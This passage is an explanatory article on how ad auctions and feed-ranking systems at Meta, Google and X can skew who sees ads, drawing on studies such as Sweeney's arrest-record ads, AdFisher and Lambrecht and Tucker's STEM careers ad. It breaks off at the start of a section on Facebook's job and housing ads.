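# Social values in engagement-optimised advertising and recommendation systems

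## How clicks and predictions decide who sees what

Advertising platforms and social media feeds are automated systems that choose what each person sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X hold far more ads and posts than anyone could look at, so they pick among them by predicting how a given person will respond. The responses they record, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time, are collectively called engagement. Each of these systems has an optimisation target, the measurable quantity its engineers built it to maximise, such as clicks per dollar of advertising or predicted comments per post.

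Engagement-optimised systems carry social values, meaning judgements about what matters or who should receive what, even when their optimisation targets don't mention fairness, women or job seekers. People choose some of these judgements, while others come from data and prices. For example, an employer can aim a job ad at every adult in a city and find that mostly men saw it. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) attributes problems like this to developers typically optimising for accurate prediction and efficient operation, while the public also expects fair results.

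### Targeting and delivery

An advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called targeting, and the platform then chooses which of those people do see it, which is called delivery. Delivery is often much more selective than targeting. If an advertiser targets two million adults and pays for ten thousand views, the platform shows the ad to at most one in every two hundred of them.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes how targeting by advertisers and delivery by Facebook fit together. The advertiser writes the ad, chooses an audience and sets a budget. The advertiser can define the audience by traits such as age and location, by an uploaded list of customers, or by a "lookalike" group that Facebook assembles from people who resemble those customers. Each time Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads whose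 audience includes that user. Researchers and journalists studied targeting for years before they gave delivery much attention, largely because delivery is hard to study without access to the company's data.

### One auction, step by step

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides these auctions by a score and not by money alone. As Instagram explains to its users, the system gathers the ads aimed at a viewer, works out a "total value" for each and shows the one with the highest. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

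**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is the amount of money an advertiser offers for one result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a particular viewer is to produce that result. Meta's models may base this prediction on the person's activity on and off its services. The quality score is based on feedback, including how often people hide the ad, and on signs of poor quality, such as sensational language or too much text in an image.

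Take two invented ads competing for two viewers:

| Viewer | Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | $10 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| First | B | $6 | 4% | 0.05 | **0.29** |
| Second | A | $10 | 3% | 0.05 | **0.35** |
| Second | B | $6 | 4% | 0.05 | 0.29 |

For the first viewer, ad A's advertiser bids $10 for a result that has a 2% chance of happening, so the bid is worth an average of 20 cents each time the ad appears. Ad B's advertiser bids less for a likelier result, and that bid is worth 24 cents. The ads have equal quality scores, so ad B wins. For the second viewer, the only difference is that the platform estimates a 3% chance of a response to ad A. This raises the value of ad A's bid to 30 cents, so ad A wins.

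Ad A is shown when its predicted rate is above 2.4%. If the predictions tend to be above 2.4% for men and below it for women, the ad will go mostly to men, even though its advertiser asked to reach everyone and bid the same amount for each person.

In practice, platforms may also pass over an advertiser who has just won an auction for the same viewer, and they may spread a budget across the day, as Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues note. Facebook has told advertisers that an ad with a higher relevance score costs less to deliver, so a favourable prediction both helps an ad win the auction and lowers its cost. According to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, the company ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

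### What automation leaves to the advertiser

Advertisers on Meta's platforms usually set a budget rather than a price for each viewer. The platform then bids for each user on the advertiser's behalf, without reporting the individual bids or what each user cost. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes an "effective bid", which the system calculates from the advertiser's bidding strategy, the amount on offer and the probability of the desired result. Advertisers can impose limits, such as a cap on the cost per result. Even so, Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the total-value formula, and that advertisers cannot see them.

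The choice of audience has been moving the same way. Under a change described in Meta's *Marketing API changes to Advantage plus audience behaviors* (2025), automated audience selection is on by default in several common cases when software creates a new group of ads, such as when the advertiser has left age, gender and interests at their standard settings. The advertiser can switch it off. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when it is on, whatever the advertiser enters becomes a suggestion, and location and minimum age are the practical hard limits. For example, a sample request in Meta's developer documentation gives an age range of 25 to 35 inside outer limits of 18 and 65.

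Under Meta's *Advantage Targeting* terms, updated in June 2026, a more modest form of automation may widen some targeting options if that brings more results at a lower cost each, but it leaves location, age, gender and exclusions as the advertiser set them. So whether "women aged 25 to 35" is a strict limit or only a suggestion can depend on the campaign.

Meta classes a campaign as Advantage+ only if the advertiser lets Meta divide the budget, choose the audience and place the ads. Excluding even one placement at campaign level disqualifies it. Before any auction, a retrieval system called Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands, which a model called GEM then ranks. A viewer can therefore miss an ad because Andromeda removed it before the auction.

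In late 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's end-to-end automated ad products were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $60 billion, according to Marketing Dive's *Meta AI bets supercharge marketing efficiency, costs*. He also described a future in which marketers supply their objectives and financial details and Meta does everything else. Meta's 2026 suite of tools comes close to that, with advertisers providing context and guidance (Hale 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). Meta also gave outside parties some control in October 2026, when it added a feature that lets third-party platforms set age ranges and gender for different elements of a campaign (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*).

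Ads for jobs, housing and credit follow stricter rules. Meta limits the categories that advertisers can use to target these ads, and after lawsuits in the United States it stopped allowing them to be targeted by age, gender or postal code. These rules restrict advertisers' choices but do not by themselves change the predictions that influence who sees the ads.

### How a feed orders posts

Feeds select ordinary posts in much the same way as ads, but without a bid. The June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how this works. The system first gathers posts from the friends, pages and groups that a person follows, and a lightweight model reduces them to about 500. Other models then predict whether the person will scroll past each post, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the page for some time. The system turns these predictions into a score for each post,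 sorts the posts by score and adjusts the order so that, for example, several videos do not appear in a row.

The predictions are based on records of ordinary behaviour. Meta's examples include how many seconds a person spent on status updates in the past 14 days and how often they scrolled quickly past a particular friend's posts in the past week.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), explains the scoring as a weighted sum. In simplified form:

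**Score = (weight for likes × predicted chance of a like) + (weight for comments × predicted chance of a comment) + (weight for shares × predicted chance of a share) + (weight for viewing × predicted viewing time)**

The terms in the ranking score vary by platform. Machine learning supplies the predictions, but in the Facebook system that Narayanan describes, people set the weights by hand. An invented example shows how much the weights can affect the ranking. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a post about a neighbourhood quarrel has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If likes and comments both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the quarrel 0.07. Raising the weight for comments to 10 puts the quarrel ahead, 0.34 to 0.20, even though users' behaviour and the predictions have not changed.

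In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its own weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The platform, since renamed X, still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted responses. The predictions now come from a neural network based on Grok, xAI's language model. When the company released code in January 2026, its engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). The network determines relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

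The choice of what to predict matters as much as the weights. Before 2012, YouTube optimised for clicks on videos, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected viewing time. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell to advertisers.

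Most large systems predict how someone will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. They judge similarity mainly by past behaviour. Age, gender and location help when someone has just joined, but matter less as the system records more of that person's behaviour. Predictions based on behaviour can still reflect such traits. Some Netflix users complained that the images advertising films seemed to match their race, with Black viewers seeing a picture of two minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, because viewing habits partly reflect race and a model can reconstruct something close to the category from those habits alone.

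The individual predictions are not very good. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The patterns are much more reliable in aggregate, where differences between men and women, or between Black and white users, would show up.

### Where social values enter

Social values can enter an ad system or a feed at three points. The first is the company's choice of target and weights. In making this choice, companies such as Facebook and X judge which responses count and by how much. The second is the recorded behaviour the system learns from, which contains people's existing habits and stereotypes. These can shape predictions of relevance, as later tests of Facebook's job and housing ads suggested. The third is competition between advertisers, which makes some people more expensive to reach than others. This is one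 proposed reason why a science careers ad reached more men than women.

Someone inside the company chooses the target and could, in principle, be asked to defend it. Past clicks and rival bids, however, can affect who sees a particular ad without anyone intending it. They can also reinforce each other. If an ad is cheaper to show to men and so collects most of its early clicks from men, the system has more evidence that men respond to it.

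### Skew and discrimination

Skew is the difference between the make-up of the people who saw an item and the make-up of a stated comparison group. If women are half of a targeted audience and 40% of the people who saw the ad, the skew is ten percentage points. The figure depends on the comparison group. If women in that audience spent less time on the platform during the campaign, comparing with the people who were online would give a smaller skew. The figure also depends on whether the measure is impressions, the number of times the ad appears, or reach, the number of different people who see it.

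A protected group is a group of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, that the law forbids discriminating on. United States law prohibits discrimination against such groups in advertising for housing, employment and credit. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of the trait, as when an employer bars women from seeing a job ad. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The closely related American doctrine is called disparate impact. An ad delivery system may discriminate indirectly by sex even if it never receives anyone's sex as an input.

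A skewed audience is not enough to establish either charge. Suppose a hospital advertises prostate-cancer screening to all the adults in a city, and 95% of the people who see the ad are men. Women have lost no useful opportunity. The same figure would be far more troubling for an ad recruiting accountants, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the advertiser or the platform narrowed the audience, whether women missed a real chance of work, and whether anyone could justify the practice that kept the ad from them.

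## Arrest-record ads next to names common among Black Americans

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether ads suggesting a criminal past appeared more often beside names common among Black Americans. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, ran the test after a search for her own name brought up the ad "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. The company's database held no arrest record under that name. Searches for three women named Jill brought up the company's ads with no mention of arrest, although its database did hold arrest records under their names.

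These ads could harm the person whose name is searched, rather than the person who sees the ad. For example, an employer looking up job applicants might see an ad suggesting an arrest beside one candidate's name but not another's.

### Choosing and searching the names

To find first names that signal race, Sweeney drew mostly on two earlier studies of birth records, one from Massachusetts and one from California, which had identified names far more common among either Black or white babies. The Massachusetts names came from an experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-associated names 50% more often than applicants with Black-associated names and equivalent résumés. Sweeney added Latanya and Latisha, for a total of 63 first names, including Black-associated names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Ebony and white-associated names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma.

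Instant Checkmate's ads appeared when a search matched an exact first and last name, so Sweeney looked for the full names of real people. She collected 2,184, some by searching for a first name with a degree such as PhD or MBA, and others from PeekYou, a site that compiles information about people's online presence. She checked the racial groupings against photographs where she could find them. Of the people pictured, 88% of those with Black-associated names appeared to be Black, and 96% of those with white-associated names appeared to be white. A few names predicted race poorly, and only about half of the men called Jamal or Leroy appeared to be Black.

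Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, Sweeney searched for each name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site that showed ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's cache and cookies before each search and varied the machines, browsers and times of day.

### The ads that appeared

The searches produced 5,337 ads, 78% of which offered public records. Several companies sold criminal histories, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest", so Sweeney's main comparison used that company's ads. On Google.com she also counted ads with the word "criminal" as suggesting an arrest.

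| Site | First names | Names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-associated | 835 | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters.com | White-associated | 1,349 | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com | Black-associated | 835 | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google.com | White-associated | 1,349 | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney applied a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if an ad's wording were unrelated to the type of name. The result was 14.32 for Reuters.com and 7.71 for Google.com. If the two were unrelated, differences at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand times on Reuters.com and less than once in a hundred on Google.com.

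On Google.com, the bigger difference was in how often Instant Checkmate ads appeared at all. About 44 appeared for every 100 Black-associated names, compared with 5 for every 100 white-associated names. A test that compares only the wording of the ads doesn't measure this difference.

The share of ads mentioning arrest varied a lot between first names. On Reuters.com, 18 of the 21 Instant Checkmate ads for men called DeShawn mentioned arrest, compared with 6 of the 26 for women called Jill. But 38 of the 47 ads for men called Dustin also mentioned it, and every Dustin for whom Sweeney had a photograph appeared to be white. The chi-square test treats every ad as an independent observation, but ads for people who share a first name may have a lot in common, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result. The gap on Reuters.com was also clearer among the names Sweeney had found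 through degrees (63% against 47%) than among those from PeekYou (57% against 51%), where the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance.

Sweeney compared her results with a standard that American regulators use for employment. They see cause for concern when one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of another's. On Reuters.com the ratio was 77%, with a neutral ad counted as the favourable outcome. The standard does not cover ads beside people's names, so this did not show that anyone had broken the law.

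### Advertiser, platform or public

Sweeney could not tell what caused the difference. Instant Checkmate might have written more arrest-themed ads for Black-associated names. Its representatives told her that the company gave Google the same text for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Even if that was accurate, the texts could still have followed a racial pattern, because last names in the United States also differ by race. In statements preserved by the AI Incident Database (2013), Instant Checkmate denied ever engaging in racial profiling, and Google said that its ad-buying service did not do so and that advertisers choose the keywords that trigger their ads.

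Google's system might instead have created the difference by learning from clicks. An advertiser could submit several texts for the same search. The system first gave each text an equal chance of appearing, then favoured whichever drew more clicks. This would produce a racial pattern if searchers tended to click on different texts for different names. Someone who associates Black people with crime, for example, might be more likely to click on "Arrested?" beside the name Darnell.

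In a hypothetical example, an advertiser submits two ad texts for every name, one that mentions arrest and one that does not. Beside Black-associated names, searchers click on the arrest text 4% of the time and the neutral text 3%. Beside white-associated names, the rates are reversed. After every 1,000 views in each group of names, the system resets each text's share of views to match its share of clicks.

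In the first round, each text appears 500 times beside Black-associated names. The arrest text gets 20 clicks and the neutral text 15. The arrest text therefore has 20 of the 35 clicks, or 57%, and receives 57% of the next 1,000 views. Those extra views bring it extra clicks, and its share rises again:

| Round | Arrest text beside Black-associated names | Arrest text beside white-associated names |
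|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% |

By the fourth round, a one-point difference in click rates has become a 40-point difference in the ads. The advertiser treated every name alike, and the system never received anyone's race. Google's real method was surely more complicated than this. The clicks also need not come from prejudice, since people might click out of alarm at finding such an ad beside their own names.

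Sweeney saw only the finished ads, which could have looked the same whether the advertiser had supplied unequal texts or searchers had clicked unequally. To tell which had happened, she would have needed to know which texts Instant Checkmate submitted for each name and how many clicks each text received. Instant Checkmate ads appeared on both sites for 228 names, and the wording differed between the sites for 186 of them. The company had evidently supplied more than one text for many names, which left Google's system to choose among them. The system could therefore have learned from clicks which text to show, but the differences in wording did not establish that such learning caused the racial gap.

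Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) revisited the question in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*. They bought Google ads on searches for 865 full names used mostly by Black or mostly by white Americans. As advertisers, they could see click figures that Sweeney could not. After six weeks, Google had shown significantly more of their ads beside Black names, but searchers clicked on the ads at virtually the same rate for both groups of names.

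Their explanation is that Google needs a certain number of views to judge an ad. People search for individual Black names less often, so the system takes longer to identify and drop a poor ad beside those names. In their illustration, the system needs 100 views to reject an ad, which exposes a third of a group of 300 people to it but only about 3% of a group of 3,000.

This explanation does not require the advertiser or the searchers to be biased. It could help explain why Instant Checkmate's ads appeared so much more often beside Black-associated names on Google.com, but it is less useful for explaining why those ads were more likely to mention arrest. An experiment run years later also cannot establish what Google's system did in 2012.

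### Simulated browsers and declared gender

Names carry information besides race. For instance, among the people Sweeney found on PeekYou, those with white-associated names tended to have a larger online presence. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) avoided this kind of problem in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* by simulating users.

Their program, AdFisher, opened Firefox browsers with no history or cookies and set each one's gender on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could view and edit the profile Google used to choose their ads. In the main experiment, in May 2014, AdFisher ran 1,000 browsers in 100 batches of ten. Within each batch, it randomly assigned browsers to male or female, 500 of each in total. All visited the same 100 employment websites, then collected the text ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* website, 43,393 in all.

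The researchers used the ads shown to 900 browsers to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, to guess whether a browser was set to male or female. They did not choose in advance which ads to compare. On the other 100 browsers, the classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing. The strongest signs of a male browser were two ads from a career coaching service for executives. They had titles such as "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only", but they promoted coaching rather than job vacancies. Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

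The researchers used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the classifier's success. If the gender setting had no effect on the ads, the labels "male" and "female" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them should not make the classifier much less accurate. AdFisher ran a million random shuffles, always within batches, and counted how often the classifier did as well as it had with the real labels. Adjusted for the team's five gender experiments, the probability of such a result by chance was below 0.00005. The test does not require the ads to be independent of one another. Datta and colleagues doubted that they were, because all the browsers received ads from the same pool, paid for from the same advertisers' budgets.

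The browsers had the same history and ran on the same machine, and random assignment alone determined which were set to male, so the gender setting very likely caused the difference. Comparing browsers only within their own batch kept changes in the ads over time from distorting the result.

The team found no significant difference in the other four gender experiments, including one in which the browsers did not visit employment sites. When it repeated the main experiment in July, the coaching service's ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few to establish a significant difference.

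### A known cause with an unknown source

Changing the gender setting changed the ads, but the experiment could not show who or what was responsible. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the original team and two legal scholars, examined the possible explanations.

Google could have directed the ads towards men on its own initiative, or the advertiser, the Barrett Group, could have asked for men. The researchers confirmed that Google's tools let advertisers target job ads by gender. The Barrett Group denied doing so and said it had sought experienced, highly paid executives over 45. Among real people, those criteria would favour men. The simulated browsers all behaved identically, so their behaviour could not have made the male ones look older or richer, but Google's system could still have linked gender to those traits using patterns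 among real users.

Google suggested that other advertisers might have bid more to reach women, leaving the Barrett Group to win mostly male viewers. The system might also have learned from earlier users that men were more likely to click on the coaching ads. Several of these causes could have acted together. Randomly assigning gender could not show which were responsible, because any of them could make the ads change when a browser's setting changed from female to male.

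### What later audits had to control for

Both studies were black-box audits, which test a system using only its inputs and outputs. They recorded Google's ads in 2012 and 2014, so they cannot show how its current systems behave. They had a lasting influence on the design of later tests. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann note in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) that neither study could separate the effects of the platform's algorithm from those of competition between advertisers and user activity.

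An auditor has to rule out other explanations before blaming the algorithm for a skewed result. The advertiser may have chosen a skewed audience, or asked for clicks when one group clicks more often than another. Differences in who was online and in what rival advertisers bid can also skew the result. For a job ad, the auditor also has to consider whether one group was more likely to have the right qualifications.

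Sweeney and the Datta team observed ads that other people had bought. Auditors who buy their own ads know the text, budget, objective and intended audience. Researchers later studied Facebook's job and housing ads using paired-ad audits, in which auditors run two ads at the same time to the same audience so that both face the same users and competing advertisers.

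## A science careers ad that reached more men than women

Outsiders could not check Google's guess that other advertisers had outbid the Barrett Group for women. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, gathered evidence on the same idea by running their own ad. In 2016 they worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to advertise it on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad read "Information about STEM careers". They aimed it at men and women aged 18 and over, but men received 28% more impressions than women.

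### The campaign and its audience

Lambrecht and Tucker initially bid at most $0.20 per click. At the end of each day, they paused any campaign that had reached more than 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones such as the United States and Switzerland, the ad had not reached 5,000 viewers after a week, so they raised the bid to as much as $0.60. At an average price of about 12 cents per click, the whole test would have cost roughly $850.

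| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Clicks, men | Clicks, women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 1,156 | 1,171 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 873 | 758 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 501 | 480 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 413 | 414 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 320 | 363 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
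| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 307 | 321 | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 3,570 | 3,507 | 0.14% | 0.18% |

The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women, and narrowest at 18 to 24, where they received 15% more. Impressions understate the difference in how many people the ad reached, because women who saw it tended to see it more times. On average, it reached 228 fewer women than men per age group in each country. That gap is large relative to the average reach of 616 people per group, with men and women counted as separate groups.

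A French experiment produced a similar result. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019), in *STEM and teens*, ran a computer science school's ad in 101 simultaneous campaigns, each targeting one high school. Girls received 24 fewer impressions than boys on average, although girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click if they saw the ad.

### Clicking, time online and local sexism

Women clicked on the careers ad at a higher rate than men in every age group, so a lack of interest among women does not explain why a system trying to collect clicks would favour men. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click on the ad, and men and women gave almost the same answers.

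This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Facebook chose which women saw the ad and may have picked only those it rated as especially likely to click, so their click rate doesn't show how other women on Facebook would have responded.

The click totals are also curiously even, at 3,570 from men and 3,507 from women. Lambrecht and Tucker considered whether Facebook might be aiming for the same number of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad to fewer people of the more responsive sex. They had no evidence of such a policy and found that clicks varied widely between age groups, though the age comparison doesn't test for balancing between men and women.

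Women also seemed to be well represented on the site. They made up 54% of Facebook's American users and, by Facebook's figures, liked about twice as many posts a month as men. An American advertiser looking for people interested in science or engineering could reach 33 million women and 26 million men.

The evidence outside the United States is less clear. Women were 59% of active users worldwide but only 44% of profiles, the same as their share of the ad's impressions. Neither the user share nor the profile share is a good baseline, because small countries counted for nearly as much as large ones in the test. Still, Lambrecht and Tucker found that the gap between men and women reached did not differ significantly between richer and poorer countries. That would be surprising if the gap came mainly from places where few women use Facebook.

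To test whether Facebook's system had learned from local prejudice, they used World Bank figures on women's employment, girls' primary and secondary education, and legal and institutional equality. If it had, the ad should have reached relatively fewer women in less equal countries. None of the four measures was significantly related to the gap in people reached. When they counted impressions instead, two measures were, but in opposite directions. The gap was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls had secondary schooling.

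The test was weak. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker grouped countries that had no data with low-scoring ones. A comparison between countries also could not detect a stereotype that the system applied everywhere.

### How rival bids can push an ad towards men

Lambrecht and Tucker favour an explanation based on price. Many advertisers particularly want to reach women. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives the example of makeup sellers. These advertisers' bids raise the price of showing ads to women for everyone else, including advertisers that have nothing to do with makeup.

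*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives an example in which two advertisers each have $30 and bid $1 to show an ad. One wants only women, and the other accepts anyone. Men and women visit the site alternately, and the auction breaks ties at random. Nobody bids against the second advertiser for men, so it wins all of them, along with half of the women. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, it has spent its $30 on 20 men and 10 women.

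Platforms also look for the cheapest results, which can widen the gap. Suppose women are more likely than men to click on an ad but cost more to reach:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Cost per impression | 1.5 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Cost per click | 75 cents | 62.5 cents |
| Clicks for $300 | 400 | 480 |

On average, one click takes 50 impressions among women, costing 75 cents in total, or 62.5 impressions among men, costing 62.5 cents. Women are 25% more likely to click, but each impression costs 50% more, so a system that minimises the cost per click spends the money on men. Clicks from women would be cheaper only if impressions among women cost less than 1.25 cents each. In practice, the system would gradually run out of cheap impressions among men, so the ad would usually reach some women too.

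### What women's attention cost

The prices that Lambrecht and Tucker paid are consistent with this explanation, even though a click cost them almost the same on average from men ($0.12086) as from women ($0.12087). They had set the same maximum bid for both, so they may have lost many of the more expensive auctions to reach women, and the averages cover only the auctions they won. Women also clicked more often, so an equal price per click implies a higher price per impression. A rough calculation from their averages gives 21 cents per thousand impressions for women and 17 cents for men.

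To better gauge the competition, they collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The gap was about 13 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at 35 to 44, but only 2 cents at 18 to 24. This roughly matches the pattern in impressions, except at ages 45 to 54, where recommended bids were only about 3 cents higher for women but men still received 37% more impressions.

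Lambrecht and Tucker also had data from an online retailer that ran the same ads separately for men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their shopping carts, and the difference was largest among younger people. A retailer like this could sensibly pay more for a woman's click.

Later price data support part of the argument. For *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market*, Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas (2024) collected Facebook's price estimates for more than 4.5 million audiences across 187 countries and 40 territories. Ads shown to women cost more per impression in 79% of the audiences, with a median difference of 19%. The median difference per click was only 1.2%, because women were more likely to click.

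However, Mehrjoo and colleagues found that ads cost more to show to women than to men in 92% of the most developed countries and only 52% of less developed ones. If price were the main cause of the skew, the careers ad's gender gap should have been bigger in rich countries, but Lambrecht and Tucker did not find that. The two datasets are more than six years apart, so prices may have changed in between.

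### The same ad on other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. Men received more impressions than women on all three. The costs below are based on the click prices or total spending they reported.

| Platform | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Click rate, women | Click rate, men | Cost per 1,000 impressions, women | Cost per 1,000 impressions, men |
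|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26,817 | 38,000 | 1.71% | 0.97% | $3.42 | $1.84 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 0.27% | 0.59% | $4.70 | $5.61 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | – | – | $0.59 | $0.71 |

Google's results fit the price explanation well, since women clicked more often than men but showing them the ad cost nearly twice as much per impression. However, Google required keywords, and ones such as "engineering careers" may have placed the ad on websites with more male readers.

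Instagram's results fit less well. A click from a woman cost $1.74, compared with $0.95 from a man, but this was because women clicked less than half as often. Showing the ad to a woman cost less than showing it to a man, as it also did on Twitter. Instagram may have favoured the group that clicked more, although the women's click rate is based on only about four clicks. The skew appeared on every platform, but its cause may have differed between them.

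Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe the auctions themselves.

### Identical ads with different budgets

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran several copies of the same Facebook ad at each of six daily budgets: $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. If women cost more to reach, an advertiser with a small budget should lose more of the auctions for them. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high ones.

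They ran the experiment once targeting all American users and once targeting audiences built from random phone numbers. The correlation between budget and the proportion of men was −0.88 in the first case and −0.73 in the second, where −1 would mean a perfect straight-line decline. Chance would very rarely produce correlations this strong.

Because the ads were identical, their content could not have caused the difference. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues did not observe rival bids, so they inferred the role of prices from the effect of the budget. A bigger budget might also change the audience in other ways, for example by using up the people whom Facebook considered most likely to click. Even so, the experiment gives better evidence that money alone can change the balance between men and women than the careers ad does. It also shows that the imbalance can reverse, so an advertiser who spends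 more may reach mostly women.

Price competition cannot explain every skew in who sees an ad. When a paired-ad audit with equal budgets finds that the two ads reached different audiences, something else must be the cause, such as the content of the ads.

### Whether a price can express a social value

One can reasonably argue that a skew caused by prices is an innocent market effect. It can arise without anyone deciding that women are unsuited to science. Retailers wanted women's attention because women were good customers, so Facebook's system got the careers website cheaper clicks elsewhere. An advertiser who cares about reaching women can pay more to do so.

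Ad prices don't necessarily reflect how much advertisers value a group. In *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets* (2024), Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues found that a model of competition between media outlets closely matched differences in ad prices between demographic groups. SIEPR's *Why advertisers pay more to reach viewers who watch less* explains that people who spend less time with a medium cost more to reach because advertisers have fewer chances to reach them. A price difference that arises this way is little evidence of how anyone views women. This scarcity also doesn't obviously explain the Facebook prices, since women were more active there than men.

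The opposing case is that the ad offered careers information. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that the market distributes such information according to the return on advertising across all industries, not according to how useful it would be to spread it. A shop's interest in selling coat racks to women can therefore reduce the number of women who hear about engineering. Some economists have hoped that competition would limit discrimination, because an employer can save money by hiring good workers whom others reject. Here, however, an advertiser saves money by reaching men instead of women, because ads shown to women cost more.

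Missing a single ad may be a small loss, since people also learn about careers from schools, friends and their own searches. Lambrecht and Tucker measured views and clicks, not job applications. But the same prices affect many other ads. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said the problem would also apply to ads for housing, insurance, health care and banking jobs. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) extends the concern to public services, where a skewed campaign can keep information from people it was meant to help, even if anti-discrimination law does not cover the ads.

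Correcting the imbalance was also harder for the careers website than the market argument suggests. Lambrecht and Tucker tried running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because its rules did not let employment advertisers exclude either sex. Retailers could still target women and bid up the price of showing them ads. Unless advertisers looked for separate figures, Facebook showed them only one average recommended bid for their whole audience, which hid the difference in price between men and women.

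The stronger argument that a value is involved concerns the optimisation target. Prices skew who sees the ad because the system looks for the cheapest clicks. In the worked example, the advertiser could instead spend the $300 on 12,000 impressions for each sex and get 432 clicks, 48 fewer than by advertising only to men. Whether equal exposure is worth losing a tenth of the clicks is a judgement about who should receive what. A company that makes cheap clicks the target has made that judgement, even if nobody there thought about women in science. The judgement would be hard to spot from the code. Lambrecht and Tucker expect that a regulator examining it would have found only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

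## Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads

Two ads can reach very different people even when their prices are the same. In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over housing ads, and the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system helped to create discrimination. Within days, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through optimization*, which, apart from the budget experiment, was mostly about the content of ads. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to test whether Facebook would show different ads to different people even when they all targeted the same audience.

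### Two ads, one audience

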